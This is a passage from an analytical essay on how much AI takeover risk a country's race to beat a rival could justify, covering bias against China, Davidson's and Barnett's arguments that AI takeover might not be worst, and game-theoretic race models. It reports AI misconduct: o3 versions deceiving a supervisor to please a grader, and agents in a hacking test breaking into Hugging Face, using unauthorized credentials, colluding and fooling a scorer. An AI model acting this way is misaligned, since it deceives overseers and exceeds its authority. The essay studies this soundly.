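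Bias can also make people underestimate a rival. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects forecasts from well-known LessWrong users and others concerned about AI, and argues that they consistently underrated China's technical ability and its interest in AI. One had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Replies pointed out that the forecasts were hand-picked, that some concerned the Party's caution about AGI, and that good Chinese models don't prove that the Party wants to race. The forecaster quoted here said that only American companies were stoking the race at the time. Even if the complaint is correct, the mistake made China seem less dangerous, so it can't be the bias Panickssery describes.

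### Correcting for bias without overcorrecting

A biased preference can still be correct. Someone who grew up hearing that the Chinese Communist Party was wicked would probably believe it whether or not it was true, so the strength of the belief is no evidence. The camps in Xinjiang are evidence, whoever cites them. A person who discovers the bias should re-examine the evidence rather than simply adopt the opposite view.

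People who try to judge their rivals fairly may overcorrect. In their last study, Waytz and colleagues offered some of 331 American partisans money for judging the other party accurately. Without the offer, people rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. With it, they rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual order. Partisans rated their own parties at 4.09 for hate and 4.66 for love, so the answers of those offered money came close to how parties see themselves. Those answers may be accurate, but parties probably flatter themselves, and a reader who took a government's own account as the standard would excuse almost anything. In 1933 George Bernard Shaw, who had visited the Soviet Union, publicly dismissed reports of a famine that was killing millions.

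Panickssery may overcorrect too. He writes that, as far as he can tell, China has never attacked a country it doesn't border or covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. But the Yuan dynasty sent fleets against Japan and Java in the 13th century, and Mao's China supported communist insurgents in South-East Asia. A commenter on *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* says that people in China feel freer to speak than Westerners think, because the list of censored topics is short. But the list includes criticism of the Party and of Xi, which a country needs most if its rulers are making a permanent mistake.

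People on both sides could help to estimate the bias. Suppose an American, counting a US-led future as 1, puts a Chinese-led one at 0.6, while a Chinese person on the same scale puts the Chinese-led future 0.1 *above* the American one. If each adds the same amount of favouritism *f* to the true gap *g*, then

*g* + *f* = 0.4 and *g* − *f* = −0.1

so *f* is 0.25 and the true gap is 0.15 in favour of the United States. In the racing example, the largest acceptable rise in takeover risk falls from 11.7 points to 4.2. It doesn't fall to zero, as it would for someone so worried about bias that they declared the two futures equal. If Chinese raters favour their own side more strongly, by the ratio of 0.38 to 0.23 in Romano and colleagues' game, the true gap is 0.21 and the limit about 6 points. The method needs honest answers, which Chinese participants may not feel safe giving about their government,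 and it can't remove a bias that both sides share.

Another check is to judge a government's traits with its name removed. A description might say whether voters can remove the rulers, whether courts can overrule them, how they treat minorities and critics, how often they have attacked other countries, how widely they share wealth, and whether officials dare to report bad news. Readers would score several such descriptions, including some of past governments, before and after learning the names. Those whose scores changed sharply could then consider what the names added to their judgment.

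A randomised version could measure the effect directly by giving every participant the same account of an imaginary AI programme, labelled "China" for half and "United States" for the rest, and comparing the average ratings. Researchers would need about 650 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, the average in Romano and colleagues' game. That is about nine times the number of people focused on existential risk in Schubert and colleagues' study.

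A country's name also carries information. China's constitution guarantees free speech, but readers who know the constitution is China's are right to expect less from that guarantee. A description that covered what a government does as well as what is in its laws would leave less for the name to add. A commenter on *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, who calls the Chinese government inhumane, suggests that the EA Forum publish textbook-level summaries of the government's political aims and beliefs. The commenter also fears that an "inappropriately charged" focus on China could do more harm than good.

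Hiding the countries' names doesn't settle which traits should count. An American's list would probably begin with elections and free speech, and a Chinese official's with order and the escape from poverty. If the country that scores higher depends on who wrote the list, people disagree about values. National bias is unlikely to explain the result if the same country scores higher on both lists.

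## What AI systems' behaviour suggests about a world run by AI

The past behaviour of AI systems, like that of a rival government, is some evidence of how they would rule, though their record is short. It bears on *T*, the value of the future after a misaligned takeover. Most of the calculations so far have used a *T* of 0. In the first racing example, the most extra takeover risk worth accepting was therefore 2.8 percentage points. That limit would rise to 5.6 points if an AI-run future were worth 0.5 on the value scale, and to 15 if it were worth 0.8.

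A high enough *T* would also mean that some human-led futures are worse than a takeover. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this is plausible.

### Human rulers compared with AI rulers

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do the same. To Davidson, current models seem more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and he thinks training explains why. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers reward models for appearing kind and helpful, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

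But neither the average AI nor the average person will take over the world. Suppose that moral character can be scored, and that any person or AI scoring below −2 would seize power given the chance. Suppose also that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, because nobody knows what values future systems will have. The AIs that seize power would then average about −2.9, compared with about −2.4 for the people who do, even though AIs are better on average. These numbers are invented, but Davidson makes the same point with a graph.

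He then argues that the graph is misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether they accept limits, such as laws and other people's property and freedom, and less on how good their long-term goals are. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI could have kind goals without being corrigible, and take over the world to pursue them. So a takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI obey, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals.

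How strongly an AI's disobedience suggests that it has bad goals depends on whether the two failures tend to happen together. Suppose that 70 out of 100 possible AIs have good goals and 30 have bad ones. If a fifth of each group disobeys, 30% of the disobedient AIs have bad goals. If a tenth of the AIs with good goals and half of those with bad goals disobey, the share is 68%. Davidson suspects that obedience may be hard to instil for reasons that don't apply to good values, which would make the first case more realistic. But a developer who fails to instil one through carelessness might easily fail to instil the other too.

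Davidson also expects people who try to take over the world to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, though he grants that some might behave better once they felt secure. Human rulers may be sadistic or vengeful, as Althaus and Baumann feared, whereas an AI whose goals were merely strange would have no reason to torment anyone.

He also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely clever, so he expects it to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats or releasing a technology that could destroy civilisation. He acknowledges that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. Competence is also an advantage only if the goals are good, because a competent AI with worthless goals would still waste the universe's resources.

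Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His most important caveat is that future training might give an AI drives that lead it to do something mostly worthless with the world. Developers were running out of internet text, and he expected them to train future systems mostly on automated tasks with automated scores, such as writing software. That might instil a drive to make progress every minute, or an aversion to doing anything the task doesn't strictly require. He still expects some of the kindness from other training to survive.

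### Objections to the comparison

One LessWrong commenter on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, apparently Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, thought its argument would hold if developers kept training AI mainly on human text, with a little feedback about its behaviour. He expected them to move to much heavier reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and thought the argument would then fail. Developers have since greatly increased their use of that kind of training.

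Another commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning often produces goals its designers didn't intend. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin had usually been. Davidson replies that people and AIs divide the world into similar concepts, so an AI's goals will at least be recognisable. That may be true, but running to the right is a recognisable goal, and a universe devoted to it would be worthless.

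The same commenter thought an AI takeover was much more likely to kill everyone than a human one, because almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant who enjoys being feared needs people to fear him. Someone replied that a Hitler with obedient AIs might have killed more than 95% of humanity and replaced them with AIs he liked better. The commenter still saw a large difference between that and extinction, since the survivors might one day escape, but this argument fails if the tyranny is permanent.

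Extra safety work makes a difference in worlds where developers would otherwise have narrowly failed to control their AI. Those AIs probably share more human values than AIs that developers had no hope of controlling. If so, the takeovers that a little more caution would prevent are less bad than the average takeover. The racing formula leaves this out because it gives every takeover the same value.

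### Whether an AI civilisation would have value of its own

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* with Scher) makes a different case for a high *T*. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he asks what a total utilitarian should think of AIs that don't share human preferences. Like MacAskill, he expects AIs that replaced humanity to build their own civilisation, so a utilitarian needs a reason to think it would contain less wellbeing than a human one.

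One possible reason is that the AIs wouldn't be conscious. Barnett doubts this. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm, so consciousness may have evolved more than once and may not be rare. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a sophisticated AI could process information in that way whether or not it obeyed people. Such an AI might enjoy making paperclips much as a person enjoys owning an expensive watch.

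The other possible reason is that humans would create more happy beings than AIs would. Barnett doubts this because he thinks people are not very utilitarian. Few want to fill space with happy minds, they breed animals mainly to eat them, and they spend most of their money on themselves and their families. AIs that learned from human writing would probably pick up human moral concepts, and could turn out more utilitarian than humans. He concludes that technical work to align AI might be roughly neutral in value for a total utilitarian, though he still thinks it is clearly good for people alive today.

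Barnett quotes Christiano's reply to people who compare AIs to humanity's children. Christiano thought it equally realistic to compare them to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit. Barnett answers that such an AI could still be conscious and get satisfaction from its profits. That is possible, but the satisfaction might be rare or weak, since nothing in the AI's goals would favour making it frequent or intense.

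The main disagreement is about whether most of the value in a civilisation comes from people trying to create it or arises as a by-product of other activities. Suppose that resources spent deliberately on creating good lives yield 1,000 times as much value as resources spent on anything else. If humans devoted 1% of their resources to this, that 1% would produce about 91% of their civilisation's value. An AI civilisation of the same size that made no such effort would be worth about 9% as much as the human one. If deliberate effort were only 10 times as productive, the AI civilisation would be worth about 92% as much. The question remains open, since MacAskill and Assadi ended up agnostic about a factor of a thousand.

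Barnett can reply that AIs might make the same effort. But his case is about unaligned AIs in general, and the ones that matter for *T* are those that have seized power. They would have overridden the wishes of nearly everyone alive, after training that may have rewarded them for fooling the people who judged their work. This is a reason to expect them to care less about others than Barnett assumes. An AI civilisation could also contain a lot of suffering. One commenter on his post thought fear and stress might be useful to AIs at work, as they are to animals. Such suffering would lower *T*, perhaps below 0.

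Another commenter argued that humans should stay in charge because that keeps options open. If it turns out that AIs would make better use of the universe, humans can hand it to them later, but AIs that had taken over might never hand it back. Barnett called this arbitrary, because waiting is also a choice. People now alive would die of old age, and a new generation with different values would replace them.

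The option to hand over control is still worth having, but only if the people in charge might use it. A permanent dictator almost certainly wouldn't, though a society that keeps reflecting might. So this argument supports human-led futures that stay open to change, but gives little support to the claim that *any* human-led future is far better than an AI takeover.

### Models that follow the grader

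Davidson's argument relies on how well current models behave. But a model that cares only about its score will behave the same as one that cares about people, as long as kindness earns a good score. In training, that score often comes from an automated process called a grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They took versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3, without safety training, from several stages of one reinforcement learning run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two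 preferences.

Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

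A model that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leaders wanted honesty whenever the grader didn't favour it. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

The same thing happened in a second task, about falsifying reports, and across 14 coding tests in which the documents were about harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the results changed much less. Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to side with the grader. An open model that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared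 with 33 for the original model.

This counts against Davidson's optimism, because after a takeover nobody would be left to reward an AI for honesty. The late version was *more* honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so an observer who saw only that condition would have thought its character had improved.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that pursue a grader's approval for its own sake from models that pursue it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to themselves. Their method can't show which kind o3 was. The difference hardly matters while someone is grading, but it would matter a great deal after a takeover. A model of the first kind might seize the grading process and give itself perfect marks forever, which would be about as empty as the mind Yudkowsky imagines replaying a single experience. It might use few resources,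 or it might use all it could reach to guard the process. A model of the second kind would ignore the graders and pursue its other goal, which could be anything, including something good.

The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and from versions that OpenAI never released. Safety training might reduce the tendency, or it might just teach a model what the graders check. But the tendency probably isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

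### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents are probably the closest thing so far to a sample of AIs that have seized something, so their motives are more relevant to Davidson's comparison than how an ordinary chatbot behaves.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The transcripts included reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and words like "wanted" are shorthand here for that reasoning and the actions that followed it. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had never approved, and about 700 joined the attack.

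Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them and fail them for cheating. They could have got full marks by handing the answers in, but instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Most agents gave several.

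| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for around 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for around 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

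None of these motives involves wanting to hurt anyone. In a separate summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mostly aimed their deception at the scorer. But getting a good mark on a broken test would be about as empty a purpose for a civilisation as any that philosophers have invented.

The way the agents pursued it looks much more human. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some took part in experiments that risked failing those tasks so that the others could learn something. Agents pressed one another to keep promises to take part. One wrote that its gut was against giving up its remaining budget, then decided that fairness required giving it up. But many of the volunteers thought they were already disqualified, so they had little to lose. One unreleased model also accounted for roughly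 95% of the activity, so most of the "peers" were copies of the agent helping them, and the help may be closer to self-interest than to altruism.

Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. The investigators found one agent that refused because it judged the attack malicious. Another decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. The group also decided not to email a researcher for access, because doing so might count as manipulation. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described AI systems that knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway.

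The agents' scruples were recognisably human, which partly supports Davidson, who doubted that AIs would care about wholly alien things. The findings fit his view that obedience can fail while other values survive, but the surviving values rarely decided what the agents did. It also isn't clear that loyalty among AIs would make an AI-run world valuable, because their kindness would benefit nobody if they had no experiences. If they did have experiences, a civilisation in which they looked after one another could be worth a good deal, as Barnett would say.

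The circumstances were unusual, because OpenAI had told these agents to hack something and had unknowingly given many of them no honest way to succeed. Commenters on LessWrong also listed the investigation's limits. The investigators couldn't run the model mainly responsible. None of their seven agreed questions covered how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had carried out a small part of the attack. One AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators stood by their conclusions.

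The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine what motives drove the agents' behaviour and how training produced those motives. Findings on these questions would help far more in estimating *T* than another account of what the agents did.

### From present models to systems able to take over

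Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She imagines a hidden group of agents inside an AI company gradually gaining control of the company and of the models it builds next. Her estimate is mainly about *p*, the chance of a takeover, but she also expects such a group to try to align newer models with its own interests. If it succeeded, the goals of fairly modest systems could shape a much more powerful one.

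Even so, an agent's conduct during a test is weak evidence about what it would do if it controlled a galaxy. The Hugging Face agents had a task and a budget, and their transcripts don't show what they would have wanted once the test no longer mattered. Systems able to take over will also have had different training, and may revise their goals as they learn more. Davidson notes that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and that AI values could shift as much as human values have since. He adds that human rulers' values would keep shifting too.

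A closer test would adapt Højmark and colleagues' method. Researchers could train a model on documents describing a world in which nobody grades or supervises it any longer, then give it control of a large simulated economy and watch what it builds. They could also put human volunteers in charge of the same economy, since Davidson's claim compares AI with humans and few people have collected data on the human side. The results would need careful interpretation, because neither the model nor the volunteers would have anything real at stake, and Højmark and colleagues worry that more capable models may detect planted beliefs.

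For now, the behaviour of AI systems is better evidence that a takeover could produce an empty future than that it would produce a cruel one. An empty future is worth about 0, better than the worst human tyrannies but worse than an ordinary human-led future. In the earlier example, the rival had a 15% chance of creating a permanent tyranny worth −2, but its future was still worth 0.125 on average, slightly more than an empty one. If AI rulers kept enough human concern to make their future worth 0.2, the takeover would be better than the rival's future.

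## Published estimates and the risk they would justify

Very few people have put a number on how good a rival's future or an AI-run future would be, and most of them did so in forum posts. These numbers are judgments, but they are useful because each one implies a limit on how much extra takeover risk is worth accepting.

### What people have estimated

One participant in an online debate about AI successors would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens, expecting them to achieve 50–90% of the value of human control, but expected only 10–30% from AIs that take over. An opponent found this ranking bizarre because AIs, unlike aliens, learn from human writing. The first participant replied that a takeover would be strong evidence that training had gone wrong, perhaps by rewarding the AI for tricking its overseers.

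The opponent's figure was surprisingly close. The opponent rated unaligned AI built tomorrow at 15%, with obedient AI built tomorrow as 100%, but admitted not having thought much about the exact numbers. The first person had spent about one working day on the question, and guessed that all the people whose judgment they would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

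Neither gave a figure for a rival government. But someone who expects aliens to achieve 50–90% should presumably expect foreign humans to do at least as well, unless a tyrant rules them. That would put *B*, the value of the rival's future, at 0.5 or more.

The most direct estimate of the gap between American-led and Chinese-led futures comes from a forum writer who simulated an AI race in code. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a future led by an international AI project is 1, the writer valued an American victory at 0.95 on average and a Chinese one at 0.8, with enough spread that a few futures were worse than extinction. The writer thought the Chinese figure should be this high because all governments would probably use the far future poorly, American officials might seize power for themselves, and which country leads might not matter much in the very long run. The writer also thought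 Xi Jinping less callous than history's worst dictators, and wouldn't give up 10% of their lifespan to avoid living like an average Chinese citizen.

The writer also guessed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10% if the United States won the race, 20% if China won it, and 15% if the United States dropped out and left China to build the technology alone. Racing scored slightly higher than dropping out, 0.754 to 0.722, which surprised the writer. But if China's risk without a race were 10% instead of 15%, dropping out would score higher, at 0.765. The writer's own estimate of the chance of doom was about 55%, far above the 10% in the code. Campaigning for the international project beat racing if the campaign had a 20% chance of success, and on the same numbers a chance of about 13% would be enough.

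In the October 2025 discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant attributed three fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a worse far future and two fifths to extra takeover risk, but didn't say how large the total harm was. Suppose an American lead brings a 10% chance of takeover and a future worth 1 otherwise. If the Chinese-led future is worth 0.9, the worse future reduces expected value by 0.09, so the extra takeover risk must reduce it by 0.06, which means a Chinese lead adds about 7 percentage points of risk. If the Chinese-led future is worth 0.5, the same split means a Chinese lead adds 60 points.

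Few people would believe the second figure, so the participant probably had a fairly small gap in mind. If a Chinese lead adds 10 points, as in the simulation, the split puts *B* at about 0.86, close to the simulation's own ratio of 0.84 (0.8 to 0.95). This agreement is weak evidence, since the two people may well read the same forums. The participant also warned that China is most likely to win if the race is close, and a close race probably raises takeover risk whoever wins. Another participant gave more weight to the safety benefits of an American lead, but wouldn't have been surprised to reverse that order within six months.

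Others doubt that the gap favours the United States. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* thought a superintelligence obedient to the Chinese Communist Party might be no worse than one nationalised by the present US administration, though the commenter expected the next administration to be better. If the two futures are equally good, winning justifies no extra takeover risk. If the Chinese-led future is worth 1.1, racing in the first example would have to *reduce* takeover risk by 2.6 points to be worthwhile.

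MacAskill's figures are the best known, but they concern a different gap, between the expected surviving future and the best feasible one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value, which he says is close to his own view. Removing every risk to survival would then gain 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. If the chance of survival is 99% and a surviving civilisation would achieve 1% of the best feasible value, the ratio is 9,801.

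These ratios don't imply that who leads matters more than whether humans survive, because the gap between the American-led and Chinese-led futures would be zero if both fell equally far short.

### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

The value people place on a rival's victory also affects how dangerous the race becomes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

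A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If a side values its own future at 1, its enmity is 1 − *B*.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Taking a win from another team is worth *se*, because the AI has a chance *s* of working either way and the team gains *e* if the AI is its own. The cut also costs *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won one time in *n* anyway and now runs a greater risk when it does. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

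*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Greater enmity or more teams increase it. A higher *μ*, meaning that capability matters more relative to cutting corners, reduces it.

The table works out the chance of disaster for two teams when *μ* is 1.

| Enmity | Value of a rival's success | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Chance of disaster if both teams know both capabilities |
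|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 29% | 54% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is only just ahead has a strong reason to cut corners. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, an enmity of 0.5 leads to a 60% chance of disaster.

The teams gain nothing from these risks. At an enmity of 0.7, two teams with no information each win half the time whether both are perfectly safe or both cut corners, but cutting corners lowers the average value of the outcome to each team from 0.65 to 0.46. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which would reduce either enmity or the number of competitors. Their model is very simple, since every team has the same enmity and can choose exactly how much risk to take. It also excludes enmities above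 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival winning.

### Takeover risk at different values

The next table uses the first racing example, in which the slow path has a 10% chance of takeover and racing cuts the rival's chance of leading from 50% to 20%. A future led by one's own side is worth 1. In the last column, the value of a future under AI rule, *T*, is 0.2, the middle of the forum estimate of 10–30%.

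| Value of the rival's future, *B* | Largest acceptable rise in takeover risk if *T* = 0 | Largest acceptable rise if *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 15 points | 19 points |
| 0.3 | 22 points | 29 points |
| 0 | 34 points | 45 points |
| −0.5 | 58 points | 81 points |
| −1 | any risk short of certainty | even a certain takeover |

In the last row, the values of the two human-led futures cancel out on the slow path, so that path is worth nothing if *T* is 0. Any chance of a better average then justifies racing. If *T* is 0.2, a guaranteed AI takeover is worth 0.2, while the slow path is worth only 0.02.

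Someone who accepts the forum estimates should be near the top of the table. To be in the middle or at the bottom, they need a reason to think the rival's future would be far worse, such as a high chance of permanent tyranny. The weight they give to suffering can also move them a long way. MacAskill estimates in draft work that moral uncertainty should lead people to weigh bad things like suffering about 4 to 10 times as heavily as good things like happiness. Suppose a rival used its resources half as well as one's own side would, but also spent 5% of them on creating suffering. Its future would be worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.05, or 0.3, with a weight of 4, and 0 with a weight of 10. The largest acceptable rise in takeover risk would therefore go from 22 points to 34 for the same future.

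### "Better dead than Red" as arithmetic

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn against this kind of reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the source of the earlier warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They compare such thinking to the slogan "Better dead than Red" and say that if several powers took that gamble, the result would be "global Russian roulette". Every row of the table with *B* at 0.5 or below gives a double-digit limit, so an official could accept a double-digit risk without hating the rival very much.

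They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at about three in a million. The formula would give a limit that low only if the rival's future were worth about 99.999% as much as one's own. Yet the rival was Nazi Germany, and Compton later wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind.

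Compton may have placed a higher value on life under the Nazis than the values in the table's lower rows, perhaps because he expected their rule to end. He may also have thought that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives, whatever the expected value. Either way, his threshold is a reason to hesitate before accepting a limit of 20 or 30 points just because the formula produced it.

### What the calculation leaves out

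The largest omission is the rival's response. In the first racing example, racing cuts the rival's chance of leading by 30 points, but in *Racing to the Precipice* both teams cut corners and each still wins half the time. With *B* at 0.3 and *T* at 0, the largest acceptable rise in takeover risk would fall from 22 points to 9 if racing cut the rival's chance only from 50% to 40%. If the rival raced just as hard, no extra risk would be worth accepting.

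In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare payoffs for two countries that each choose whether to race. On the view they oppose, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other country does. They lower the payoff for a two-sided race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning may not bring dominance.

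The numbers are meant only as rankings, and the revised rankings alone don't refute the case for racing. If the other country's choice is fixed, racing does as well as holding back when the other country holds back (3 against 3) and better when it races (1 against 0). The argument for holding back depends on one country's decision affecting the other's. For example, if the other country has a 20% chance of racing against a cautious rival and a 60% chance against one that races, holding back has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 1.8.

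They also admit in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, letting the rival race alone could be better than joining in, and the 1 and the 0 should change places. Holding back would then be at least as good as racing, whatever the other country did. So the ranking of these two payoffs depends on how a rival-led future compares with extinction, which is the question the payoffs were supposed to help answer.

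Winning may also give a country less control over the future than the formula assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and the rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Suppose the winner shapes the future only half the time, and otherwise the two countries share power in a world worth 0.65, midway between the values of their futures. With *B* at 0.3, the largest acceptable rise in risk falls from 22 points to about 12.

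Racing could also make a future led by one's own side worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. If the secrecy and concentrated power of a race cut the value of such a future from 1 to 0.8, the limit on added takeover risk falls from 22 points to about 6. If they cut it below about 0.74, racing is worse than the slow path even with no added takeover risk.

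The limit also depends on the starting risk. One participant in the October 2025 discussion thought that modest spending on safety might still leave about a 50% chance of takeover. With a starting risk of 50% instead of 10%, and *B* at 0.3, the limit is 12 points. In another forum debate, someone argued that even if the chance of doom is 95%, the remaining 5% makes it very important which country is first. Which country is first matters only within that 5%, so the limit is about 1 point.

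The example's 50% chance that China leads if the United States goes slowly may be too high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear to be racing. According to *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and China has been refusing Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington lifted its ban on selling them. If China's chance of leading on the slow path were 25%, and racing cut it to 20%, then with *B* at 0.3 the largest acceptable rise in takeover risk would be less than 4 percentage points.
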